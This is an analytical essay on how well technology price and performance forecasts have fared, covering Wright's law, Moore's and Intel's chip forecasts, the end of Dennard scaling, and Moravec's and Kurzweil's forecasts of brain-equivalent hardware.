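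Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts on 51 technologies with Wright's law in the form of a random walk, and it did only slightly better than the Moore-type trend. The test favored Wright's law, because they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. They show mathematically that production data adds so little because a cumulative total smooths out good and bad years, and a total that grows smoothly and exponentially carries nearly the same information as the date. An earlier study by Stephen Alberth had found Wright's law far better, but it measured the horizon in doublings of production rather than in years.

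A long-range forecaster still has to choose between the laws, because their forecasts diverge when the growth rate of production changes. If the growth rate of cumulative memory production halved for the next ten years, Wright's law would forecast a 9-fold fall in price instead of a 75-fold fall, while the Moore-type trend would still forecast a 90-fold fall. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to tell which law forecasts prices better in them. They suspected that the Moore-type trend would do worse over longer horizons, partly because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

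It is also hard to show that higher production lowers costs, because lower prices increase demand and therefore production. The Second World War provides a cleaner test, because armies did not order tanks and aircraft in response to falling prices. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that production experience and progress unrelated to it contributed about equally to the fall in wartime costs. By contrast, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites work showing that performance improved exponentially even in fields where the number of patents, a rough measure of effort, did not grow exponentially. The dispute remains unresolved. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) uses a Moore-type trend for its main forecasts because Wright's law would have required a scenario for future production.

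Anyone who uses Wright's law must also decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the machines that split water to make hydrogen, finds that the same learning rate leads to materially different forecasts depending on how much learning is shared across regions and product variants. The error formula for the random walk doesn't cover this uncertainty.

### Would experts do better?

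Experts might forecast prices better than a two-parameter formula because they can know about a new factory or a looming shortage before it affects prices. The best direct comparison comes from energy rather than computing. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts for six energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came from surveys of experts and from four models based on time or cumulative deployment.

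The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to a summary published by the Italian climate research centre CMCC. The experts' main fault was overconfidence. This agrees with reviews cited in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which found that actual costs too often fell outside the ranges experts had given. Experts can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

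Meng and her co-authors do not claim that models beat experts in general. They studied only six technologies, all from one sector, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead. Government support for clean energy also affected most of the six at once, so the result is closer to one observation than to six independent ones.

Nearly all the forecasts in this comparison, from both models and experts, were too pessimistic. Central forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts beyond 11 years tended to be too optimistic, so neither result justifies adjusting every forecast in the same direction. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too high.

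Experts are still useful when a technology is too new to have a price record. They are poor at estimating its future cost, but they can rate how complex its design is and how much each installation needs customising. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that Sievert and colleagues turned such ratings into learning rates in 2024, using older technologies as a guide. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

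### Were the tested technologies too well behaved?

Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their 66 technologies because the data did not show a significant improvement. The excluded technologies included crude oil, sugar, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year. They applied this filter to each complete price series, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known that it would be excluded. A technology whose price fell for ten years and then rose for ten might also have been excluded, even though it would have produced some of the largest errors in the study.

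This objection is strong for new technologies and weaker for established ones. None of the 13 excluded technologies was computer hardware, and all four hardware series passed easily, though four is a small number. Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals, many of them from a single 1972 consultancy report. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn of a strong sample bias because the series come from published studies of cost declines, which seldom cover products that never got cheaper. The error ranges for memory therefore depend on the assumption that memory prices behave like polystyrene prices, after adjusting for memory's faster decline and greater volatility.

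The products being priced also change in quality. A television from 1950 and one from 1970 each count as one unit, although the later one is better, so the price series understates how much buyers gained. Making electricity cleaner and safer added to its cost, so its progress looks slower than it was. The data also mix manufacturers' costs with market prices. Farmer and Lafond argue that all this adds noise, and that forecasts from cleaner data would probably be more accurate. This seems right for forecasts of the price series itself, but not for forecasts of what a task will cost, since a transistor in 2036 may do a different amount of useful work than one does today.

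The most serious objection is that trends can break, as they have for both memory and processors. The random walk model gives each technology a single drift, so it cannot represent a lasting change in trend. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their data. They reply that their hindcasts included these breaks, so the errors from which they derived θ already reflect them. They also found that forecasts kept improving as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes. If breaks were frequent, shorter windows would have done better because they leave out more of the data from before a break.

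This is good evidence that breaks are too rare to ruin the average forecast. It is much weaker evidence about a particular forecast, because pooling averages the errors from a few broken trends over all 53 technologies. The resulting range is too wide for a technology whose trend will hold and too narrow for one whose trend is about to change. Breaks can also make costs fall faster. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, estimates that in the late 2010s each doubling of onshore wind power cut its cost by 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. A forecaster who expects a break can widen the range on both sides, but the formula doesn't identify which technologies need a wider range.

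## Which computer hardware trends broke, and who foresaw it?

The clearest break in a hardware trend was in processor clock speed, which stopped rising in the mid-2000s after decades of rapid growth. Engineers had described the physical cause in 1974, yet in 2001 Intel still forecast that clock speeds would increase more than tenfold by 2010. Other forecasters made the opposite mistake of expecting chips to stop improving soon.

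### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore's law began as a forecast about manufacturing. Putting more components, such as transistors, on a chip lowers the cost of each component, until so many chips come out defective that the cost rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and to 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this forecast on five data points.

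The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over those ten years. Moore's forecast implied about ten, so it was too high by a factor of about two, or one year too early. This comparison is a little loose, because when Moore reviewed the decade he plotted the most complex chips on sale rather than the ones with the cheapest components. His cost forecast, a tenfold fall in five years, or 37% a year, is harder to check. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he reported that costs had fallen several thousand-fold since the first integrated circuits, which is roughly 40% a year. That fits his forecast but doesn't isolate 1965 to 1970.

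Moore's 1975 paper is the better forecast. Annual doubling since 1959 implied that the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold, and Moore split this growth into its causes. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines fit 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these explained a factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Because this largest source of growth was nearly exhausted, he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

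The annual doubling of components per chip slowed to a doubling about every two years. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Patrick Gelsinger of Intel found that the transistor count of Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since the first one. A forecast that assumed annual doubling from 1975 to 1985 would have predicted 32 times as many components as one that assumed doubling every two years. Moore also forecast in 1975 that chips would have several million components within ten years. Intel's 386 processor, with 250,000 transistors in 1986, is a poor test of that forecast, because processors pack components less tightly than memory and the chip he had plotted for 1975 was a memory chip.

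### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Intel published forecasts of clock speed and transistor counts for two decades, and Albert Yu, its head of microprocessor products, checked some of them in *The Future of Microprocessors* (1996).

| Forecast made | Target year | Clock speed forecast | Clock speed outcome | Transistors forecast | Transistors outcome |
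|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1996 | 150 MHz | 200 MHz | 8 million | 6 million |
| 1989 | 2000 | 250 MHz | 1.5 GHz | 50 million | 42 million |
| 1996 | 2006 | 4 GHz | under 5 GHz | 350 million | over 400 million in 2007 |
| 2000 | 2005 | 10 GHz | under 5 GHz | 400 million | over 400 million in 2007 |
| 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | under 5 GHz | 1 billion | over 800 million in 2007 |

The transistor forecasts were all close. The clock speed forecasts were too low by a factor of six for 2000, then too high by a factor of at least two for 2005 and at least four for 2010.

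Sources differ on the deadline for 10 GHz processors. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) gives "the next five to 10 years", while the list that Intel supplied for AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* gives 2005. The forecast failed by either deadline. In 2015, a reader commented under the AnandTech article that the nearest thing to a 10 GHz processor ran at 5 GHz, half the forecast speed. Other readers were still joking about the wait in 2020, which makes the 2005 date at least fifteen years too early.

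*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out rules for shrinking transistors so that a chip can do more work without giving off more heat, which engineers call Dennard scaling. If every length in a transistor and its voltage fall by a factor of 1.41, the transistor takes half the area and can switch 1.41 times as fast. A chip of the same size then holds twice as many transistors and performs 2.8 times as many switching events per second. The energy of each event is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of 1.41 × 1.41², which is also 2.8, and the chip's heat output stays the same.

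If the voltage can't fall, the energy per event drops only by a factor of 1.41, and the same faster, denser chip gives off twice the heat. Even if the clock speed stayed the same, heat would rise by 41%.

Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current even when they are off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the voltage that turns them on comes down. The size of this effect depends on temperature, which doesn't fall as transistors shrink. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports that supply voltages fell slowly, if at all, from the 130 nm generation onwards. (Chip generations are named after a feature size in nanometres, or billionths of a metre.) Current also leaked through the insulating layer under each transistor's gate, and this leakage became significant once the layer was less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape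 of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). The same article dates the end of clock speed growth to 2007, while MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* dates it to 2004.

Part of the growth in clock speeds could not have lasted anyway. Gelsinger attributed the preceding decade's 50-fold rise to a 13-fold gain from better manufacturing and a fourfold gain from changes in processor design. Horowitz and his co-authors attribute most of a 30-fold rise in heat per unit of area to such design changes. That rise occurred while voltages were still falling.

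Dennard and his colleagues wrote in 1974 that leakage below the turn-on voltage would not scale. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review of the technical literature, finds the same warning in textbooks and in a 1995 paper that predicted no serious trouble before 2004. Gelsinger himself gave the warning, and The Register (2001) quotes him as saying that no one "wants to carry a nuclear reactor in their laptop onto a plane". His paper shows that existing trends would lead to impossible power consumption by 2008, and it recommends putting several processors on one chip, which the industry then did. Its last paragraph nevertheless predicts clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz.

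It is unclear how he reconciled his clock-speed forecast with the power problem. He may have thought that new designs would solve the problem and let clock speeds keep rising, but he calls the forecast bold and gives no calculation for it. Intel's 1989 forecast had been far too low, which may have made him less cautious.

The rest of the industry was only somewhat more careful. A table from its 2001 roadmap, reproduced by Kahng (2002), shows clock speed rising from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007. In 2007, the industry's planners started their projections from 4.7 GHz and allowed a rise of at most 25% per chip generation. Kurzweil had copied the roadmap's clock forecasts into a 2005 book, as MIRI points out, so a reader might have mistaken two copies of the same wrong forecast for independent evidence.

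### Forecasts that Moore's law was about to end

The chip industry's roadmap also warned that chip features might stop shrinking. According to ITRS (2001), a later international edition, the US industry drew up the first roadmap in 1992 to set out what manufacturers would need over the next 15 years. In the 1999 edition, so many requirements for the 100 nm generation had no known solution that people spoke of a "Red Brick Wall", after the red cells that marked them. The wall could block further shrinking by 2005, and ITRS (2001) said the industry might reach it as early as 2003.

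Intel kept to its schedule for shrinking transistors even as it fell far behind its schedule for clock speed. In 2000 it forecast that it would reach 70 nm in 2005, according to AnandTech's *The future of Intel's manufacturing processes*. In November 2003 it announced working 65 nm memory chips and plans for production in 2005 (Intel 2003). By 2007 it had 45 nm processors with new transistor materials.

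Both the 10 GHz forecast and the Red Brick Wall depended on leakage. Engineers stopped the leakage through the insulating layer by replacing it with a hafnium-based material, which had been in development since the mid-1990s, and transistors kept shrinking. They found no comparable fix for leakage below the turn-on voltage, so clock speed stalled. Someone in 1999 could have known all the relevant physics and still not known which of the two problems had a solution. The roadmap said that the wall "could" block progress, and part of its purpose was to show suppliers where to look for a way through.

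The 1997 edition's dates were too late. It assumed a new chip generation every three years, but the 1999 ITRS noted that the schedule had moved forward by at least a year and that the interval might be shrinking to two. Missing this speed-up was a milder form of the same pessimism.

People outside the roadmap were pessimistic too. Peter Coffee, a technology journalist, recalls in *Don't Sell Tech Growth Short* (2006) that the conventional wisdom in 1995 was that the x86 design, the standard in personal computers, was too complex for clock speeds to keep rising at their old rate. Many thought further progress might require different materials. Moore said in 1995 that "this is not going to stop soon", and he was right for at least another decade.

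Reputation did not help much in choosing whom to believe. In a chapter of *Understanding Moore's Law* (2006), Moore recalls a panel about the industry's future. Haggerty, the panelist he had considered most perceptive, vastly underestimated how many logic gates the world would use. The industry achieved what another panelist, Knowles, had predicted, though Moore had thought that prediction ridiculous.

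Forecasts of when chip features will stop shrinking are easy to get wrong because a misjudged size limit can shift the date by more than a decade. Intel planned to shrink lengths by 30% every two years, or tenfold in about 13 years. At that pace, an engineer who puts the smallest workable feature at 100 nm when it is really 10 nm predicts the end about 13 years too early. Moore avoided this error in 1975 by saying only that he expected no basic problems down to about one micrometre (1,000 nm), without predicting that progress would stop there.

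Byte's *Limits of computing* (1998) is a partial exception. It forecast limits on feature size and clock speed for 2010, and in 2011 its author judged both forecasts to be within an order of magnitude of the truth, "as close to a bullseye as one can hope for". He deserves credit for expecting a limit on clock speed three years before Intel forecast 20 to 30 GHz. But feature size shrank by an order of magnitude in the 13 years between his forecast and his assessment, so coming within an order of magnitude is a loose test of that forecast.

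The economist Kenneth Flamm describes how chipmakers, equipment suppliers and customers used Moore's prediction to coordinate, first informally and then formally. Companies that all plan for the same date tend to meet it, so the good record of transistor forecasts is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for technologies that nobody coordinates.

### Late machines and the cost of a transistor

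Coordination did not always work. Intel said in 2000 that it would make its 70 nm chips, due in 2005, with extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints finer lines using light of a very short wavelength. The chips arrived on time without it. EUV's light sources remained too weak for mass production for years, and the first chips made with it went on sale around 2019, about 14 years late. Manufacturers kept shrinking features with older machines by printing some layers in several passes, which added steps and cost.

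Wafers also stopped getting larger. Manufacturers cut many chips from each silicon wafer, and *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a set of conference slides, says that past moves to bigger wafers offset the rising cost of processing them. In 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC said they aimed to start moving from 300 to 450 mm wafers in 2012, but no chipmaker has put 450 mm wafers into production. The obstacle was economic, since equipment suppliers would have had to redesign their machines for a handful of customers.

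Both delays affect the cost of a transistor, which matters more to a price forecaster than its size. Shrinking lengths by 30% doubles the number of transistors in a given area. If processing that area costs the same, the cost per transistor halves with each generation. That cost then falls 21% a year when generations are three years apart and 29% a year when they are two years apart. Flamm estimated a historical average decline of 20 to 30% a year for as long as the progression continued, which closely matches these rates. But if the cost of processing the area also doubles, the cost per transistor does not fall.

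Chip processing had been getting more expensive for a long time. Yu reported in 1996 that the cost of a leading factory had risen from $200 million in 1986 to $2 billion, more than anyone at Intel had expected. Intel had already cut its forecast for 2000 from 50 million transistors per chip to 40 million, which Yu attributed to the cost of a larger chip rather than any technical limit.

Around 2012, some chip designers that outsource manufacturing began to argue that cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm generation. Intel maintained that its own costs were still falling. Both claims could be true, because Intel had its own factories and its own transistor density, while the designers were describing the prices they paid. Flamm concludes from the price evidence only that declines slowed. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) is more optimistic, concluding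 that the value of new chip processes kept rising as shrinking slowed, but its definition of value includes performance and power as well as cost.

The dispute matters to anyone extending the trend. A forecaster in 2012 who assumed that prices would keep falling 25% a year would have expected transistors to be 18 times cheaper by 2022. If the designers were right, that forecast was too optimistic by most of that factor, even though chips kept gaining transistors throughout.

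### Hard disks

The trend in hard-disk prices broke more clearly. In Farmer and Lafond's data, prices fell by about 44% a year. In late 2011, floods in Thailand shut down disk factories and prices jumped. Prices fell much more slowly than before even after the factories recovered, so the floods can't explain the lasting slowdown. Manufacturers were finding it harder to pack data more densely, and few were left to compete, though it is unclear how much each of these contributed.

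If the decline slowed to 15% a year, the fall over ten years would be fivefold instead of the 330-fold implied by the old trend, so extrapolating that trend would give an error of a factor of about 65. The simple random walk's typical error for disks over ten years was a factor of 3.5. No forecaster appears to have predicted when this break would happen, and the timing of a flood is hard to predict.

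Price per gigabyte doesn't measure a disk's speed. The Computer History Museum's *2015* notes that disk speed improved far more slowly than disks' other measures, because a disk has to spin and an arm has to move. That limit was visible for decades, and it helped solid-state drives replace disks where speed mattered.

### A ten-year projection, checked by its author

Coffee's 1995 forecast is unusually easy to check because he gave a price and a speed and later published the outcome. He started from two Intel processors, a 16 MHz chip that sold for $390 in 1988 and a 66 MHz chip that sold for $501 in 1993 and was 7.8 times as fast. He treated this as growth of 45% a year in speed and 5% a year in price. Extending that growth for ten years, he projected an 870 MHz processor, 42 times as fast as the 66 MHz one, for $790. He told his audience that this was a bit daring.

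In 2006 he could buy a 2 GHz dual-core processor (two processors on one chip) for $320. He concluded that price-performance was almost 12 times better than he had forecast, and that people underestimate what ten years will bring.

His figures don't support so large an error. He says the new chip does seven times the forecast work, but he seems to have left out the threefold gain in work per clock cycle that he had forecast. By his own estimates, each core did about 60% more per cycle than the old chip, so the two cores together were about 97 times as fast as the 66 MHz processor. That is 2.3 times the forecast speed at 40% of the forecast price, or about six times the forecast price-performance.

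Much of the remaining error comes from mismatched dates. Coffee added ten years of growth to a 1993 chip but compared the result with one he could buy in 2006. Thirteen years of growth would have given a processor about 125 times as fast for roughly $900. Compared with that projection, his trend overestimated speed slightly and price greatly, and was wrong about price-performance by a factor of about two. One chip, which wasn't the fastest on sale, can't show that extrapolation works in general, but the comparison does show how easily a forecaster can misjudge his own record, even when he has kept the charts.

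His other forecast, for internet access, was a 610 kilobit-per-second modem for $240 by 2005. By 2006 he had four times that speed through a device that came free with his subscription. He reasonably asked what price-performance means when the hardware costs nothing, since the cost had moved into the monthly bill.

### The gain or the measure?

Forecasters mostly misjudged which measure of processors would improve. Intel was nearly right about transistor counts but badly wrong about clock speed, because the extra transistors went into additional cores. Gelsinger had explained why they should be used that way. Under Pollack's rule, doubling the area of a single processor makes it only about 1.4 times as fast, while using two separate processors nearly doubles the output on work that divides easily, such as business transactions.

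Much computing work is hard to split into parallel tasks, though, and Horowitz and his co-authors warn that the application often limits what parallel hardware can achieve. Programs that had to run one step at a time suffered when clock speeds stopped rising, so for them a forecast of 10 GHz overstated the gain in performance as well as the clock speed. Disk forecasts also overstated the real gain, because buyers got less cheap storage than the trend had implied, and forecasts of transistor costs after 28 nm may have done the same.

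Intel's largest forecasting error in Yu's review was about sales rather than hardware. While the Pentium was still being designed, the company expected to sell about three million of them in 1995. It sold close to 60 million.

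## Did the machines promised at a named price arrive on time?

A forecast that names a machine, a price and a year is hard to excuse when it fails, but some authors have offered many excuses. The two best-known examples promised a cheap computer with the power of a human brain. One was nearly right about speed, and the other was wrong by at least a factor of ten on its author's own figures. People who promised cheap computers for schools and homes missed their prices by less than a factor of two, but were much further off on how many machines they would deliver and what people would do with them.

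### A brain for $1,000

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The retina handles about ten images a second, each of a million points. Moravec, a roboticist, knew that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per point, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS.

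Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement proves little. He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses.

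Moravec argued that a human-like machine would make economic sense once its "brain" cost about $1,000. From the prices of 150 computers built since 1900, he predicted that "the required hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s" and that 100 million MIPS would reach home computers "before 2030". He put the computers that AI researchers were using in 1998 at 500 MIPS. If a $1,000 machine did about as much, its power had to grow 200,000-fold to reach 100 million MIPS, doubling every 15 to 22 months to get there in the 2020s. Moravec believed that computers were already doubling in power every 12 months, which would have reached the target by 2016, so his forecast left some margin.

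Ray Kurzweil made bolder forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He wrote that by 2009 a $1,000 personal computer "can perform about a trillion calculations per second", and that by 2019 a $4,000 device would match the brain, with both prices in 1999 dollars. He put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, allowing 200 a second for each of 100 trillion connections. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, a difference that would take about 15 years to cover at one doubling every two years.

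Kurzweil's forecasts of a billion calculations a second per dollar in 2009 and five trillion in 2019 also imply a 5,000-fold gain in ten years, or a doubling every ten months. In 2005 he halved his estimate of the brain's computing power but cut the price of a machine to match it to $1,000, with a date of around 2020, according to Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005). After inflation, the new forecast required more than twice as much computing per dollar as the one in his book.

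### Which chip, and which arithmetic?

Many instructions only move or compare data, so an instruction is not the same as a FLOP. Grace (2015) converts 2.3 million MIPS to about a trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, Moravec's estimate for the brain becomes 4.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Counting every instruction as one floating-point operation gives 10^14 FLOP/s.

| Forecast | Speed promised, FLOP/s | Budget in the target year's money | FLOP/s per 1999 dollar |
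|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil for 2009 | 10^12 | $1,290 | 10^9 |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 2 × 10^16 | $6,140 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Moravec for the 2020s | 4.3 × 10^13 to 10^14 | $1,590 in 2020 | 4 × 10^10 to 10^11 |

The next table compares these promises with chips whose list price left enough of the budget for the rest of the computer. The speeds are theoretical peaks, in trillions of operations a second. "Matrix" means the chip can reach that speed only when multiplying grids of numbers, the main operation in AI.

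| Promise | Chip | Arithmetic | Peak speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion in 2009 | Intel Core i7-920 processor | 32-bit | 0.085 | 12 times too slow |
| | Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card | 32-bit | 0.9 | roughly met |
| | Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card | 64-bit | 0.08 | 13 times too slow |
| 20,000 trillion in 2019 | AMD Ryzen 9 3950X processor | 32-bit | 1.8 | 11,000 times too slow |
| | Four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards | 32-bit | 54 | 370 times too slow |
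| | Four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards | 16-bit matrix | 430 | 46 times too slow |
| 43 to 100 trillion in 2020 | AMD Ryzen 9 3950X processor | 32-bit | 1.8 | 24 to 56 times too slow |
| | Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics card | 32-bit | 30 | 1.4 to 3.4 times too slow |
| | Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics card | 16-bit matrix | 119 | met |

Kurzweil's 2009 forecast came true only if graphics cards count. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counts them, allowing up to $600 for the card, $100 for the motherboard and $300 for everything else. One of his examples, an ATI card at about $500, reached 2 trillion operations a second. This is a fair reading of "can perform", but a buyer who ran ordinary software on the processor got less than a tenth of the promised speed. Scientists who needed 64-bit precision didn't get the promised speed from the Nvidia card either.

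Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 failed on every chip, although the size of the miss depends heavily on how speed is measured. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) puts an Apple computer with a 3.2 GHz clock at about 3 billion operations a second, which would be nearly 7 million times too slow. The 3 billion figure is much too low, because a modern processor completes many operations in each clock cycle. The same post gives 11 trillion for a version costing over $10,000, which is 1,800 times too slow. Even by the most generous count, which includes 4-bit whole-number operations, four of Nvidia's 2019 cards fell short by a factor of about 12.

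At one doubling every two years, a 370-fold shortfall takes 17 years to close and a 46-fold shortfall takes 11. Measured against Moravec's estimate of the brain, however, the four cards would have passed in 2019 on 16-bit matrix arithmetic. At 32-bit precision, they would have passed the lower version of his figure, 43 trillion, but reached only about half of the higher one. Later estimates of the brain run as high as 10^22 FLOP/s, far above anything in the table.

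Moravec's speed forecast looks good. The RTX 3080 launched in September 2020 at $699, though few buyers could find one at that price for many months. It passed both versions of his target on 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The $999 RTX 5080, released in January 2025, passed the lower version at 32-bit precision with 56 trillion FLOP/s. The higher version has not yet been met at that precision, but its deadline is the end of 2029. An error of a factor of two or three is much smaller than the random walk model predicts for a forecast made 22 to 32 years ahead.

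Moravec might not agree that his forecast passed. He separated universal computers, which can run any program, from special-purpose ones, and rated Deep Blue at only 1,000 MIPS outside chess. A circuit that multiplies matrices is somewhat specialized too, like Deep Blue's chess chips. His forecast of "the required hardware" also covered memory, where it is failing badly. A home computer with 32 gigabytes of working memory has about a three-thousandth of the 100 terabytes he called for. A hundred terabytes would have cost about $250,000 in early 2025, before prices rose.

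Moravec lost confidence in his dates over time. In a later text quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, he compares the personal computers of 2008 to 0.1 gram of nervous tissue. By his conversion, that is 5,000 to 7,000 MIPS, little more than a tenfold gain since 1998, whereas annual doubling would have produced a thousandfold gain. By 2009 he thought closing the gap would take another 20 to 30 years, according to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*.

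AI Impacts, a research group, knew of no evidence for the slowdown he described. In 2015 Grace priced a billion FLOP/s at about $3, compared with about $1 on his original curve. Graphics chips may explain the disagreement, since they kept improving after ordinary processors had slowed. If so, his original forecast was more accurate than his correction.

### What the machine would do

Moravec believed that AI improves about as fast as researchers' hardware, so he expected human-like robots once computers were cheap enough. Kurzweil treated hardware as necessary but not sufficient. His chapter on 2019 predicts both the brain-scale computer and a consensus that no computer had yet passed a valid Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He was wrong about the hardware but right about the Turing test. His hardware prediction for 2009 roughly came true,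 but his prediction that people would create most of their text by dictating to a computer did not.

A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a grading of Kurzweil's forecasts, noticed the same split. The reader thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, even though speech transcription and translation apps became good only in the last few years before 2019. This pattern is odd because Kurzweil bases his forecasts on hardware trends.

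Moravec's $1,000 threshold also rests on a mistake about who would pay. He wrote that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. AI developers have since spent far more than that on single models. The reason for such spending appears elsewhere in his paper, where he describes large factory computers that train a program once, after which its makers copy it into huge numbers of modest robots.

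AI Impacts has a simpler objection to the threshold. A $1,000 brain that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and its work could be worth several hundred times as much. Buyers should therefore be willing to pay far more than $1,000, and to start buying more than a decade before the price falls that low. A forecaster can predict the price trend correctly and still misdate a technology's arrival by misjudging the price at which people will start to buy it.

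### How 86% becomes 7%

Kurzweil counts 147 predictions for 2009 in his book and grades 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He combines the first two groups to report 86% accuracy. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, graded the predictions independently and found roughly half of them right. The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives Armstrong's totals as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

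Luu's 7% comes from a different list, the predictions collected on Kurzweil's Wikipedia page, which he graded because a magazine article had cited it in support of the 86%. These predictions come from several books and cover several decades, so the two figures differ because the predictions were different as well as the grading standards.

Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers, by contrast, graded the same book for the same year. Lateness explains only a little of their disagreement. Kurzweil uses "essentially correct" for predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two, and removing them lowers his score from 86% to 78%. His defence of them is reasonable. He predicted that supercomputers would perform 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009, when the fastest machines performed one or two million billion. IBM's Sequoia reached the predicted speed in 2012. His figure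 for 2009 was therefore too high by a factor of ten or more, but the machine was only three years late. A ten-year forecast with that delay would barely count as correct under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used.

Most of the gap comes from how loosely Kurzweil interprets the wording of his predictions. He marks as correct the prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing among other evidence a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also counts as correct the claim that most portable computers would lack keyboards, because cameras and music players contain computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes him for defending such claims as technically correct when most people would have understood them differently.

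He marks as correct his prediction that volunteers' computers, linked over the internet, would form virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. But the largest such network he cites ran at 3.9 million billion operations a second, less than a fifth of his figure for the brain.

The score also depends on how a grader divides a passage. If a passage makes five claims and four come true, grading each claim separately gives 80%, while requiring the whole passage to be right gives zero. Independent graders can also be unfair. One reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that when graders misunderstand a prediction, their version is more likely to be false than true, which lowers the score.

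Armstrong's volunteers disagreed most about the prediction that, by 2019, computing would be so widespread that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports a standard deviation of 1.7 for their ratings. The maximum on a five-point scale is about 2, when half the graders choose each extreme, so some must have thought the claim plainly true and others plainly false. The answer would also have depended on where a student lived, such as in a rich suburb or in rural Peru.

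Armstrong's figure of one half is a better guide to the accuracy of ten-year forecasts of this kind than 86% or 7%, because people other than the forecaster graded a complete list. For twenty-year forecasts, his figure drops to about a quarter, even counting the weakly true predictions.

### The $100 laptop

In January 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced a $100 laptop for schoolchildren in poor countries. His non-profit, One Laptop per Child, started mass production in November 2007 at about $188 a machine, about 70% over the target after adjusting for inflation. This was not bad for an engineering forecast made nearly three years ahead, since ordinary laptops cost several times as much.

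Negroponte's forecast of volume was far too high. He estimated that up to 150 million machines a year could ship by the end of 2007, according to Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma in *One Laptop per Child: Vision vs. Reality* (2009). By June 2009, only a few hundred thousand had reached users. The eventual total was about three million, most of them in Peru and Uruguay. He had planned to sell to education ministries in very large quantities, but several governments that expressed interest never placed the orders. A lower price would probably have helped, but price alone can't explain a shortfall of more than a hundredfold.

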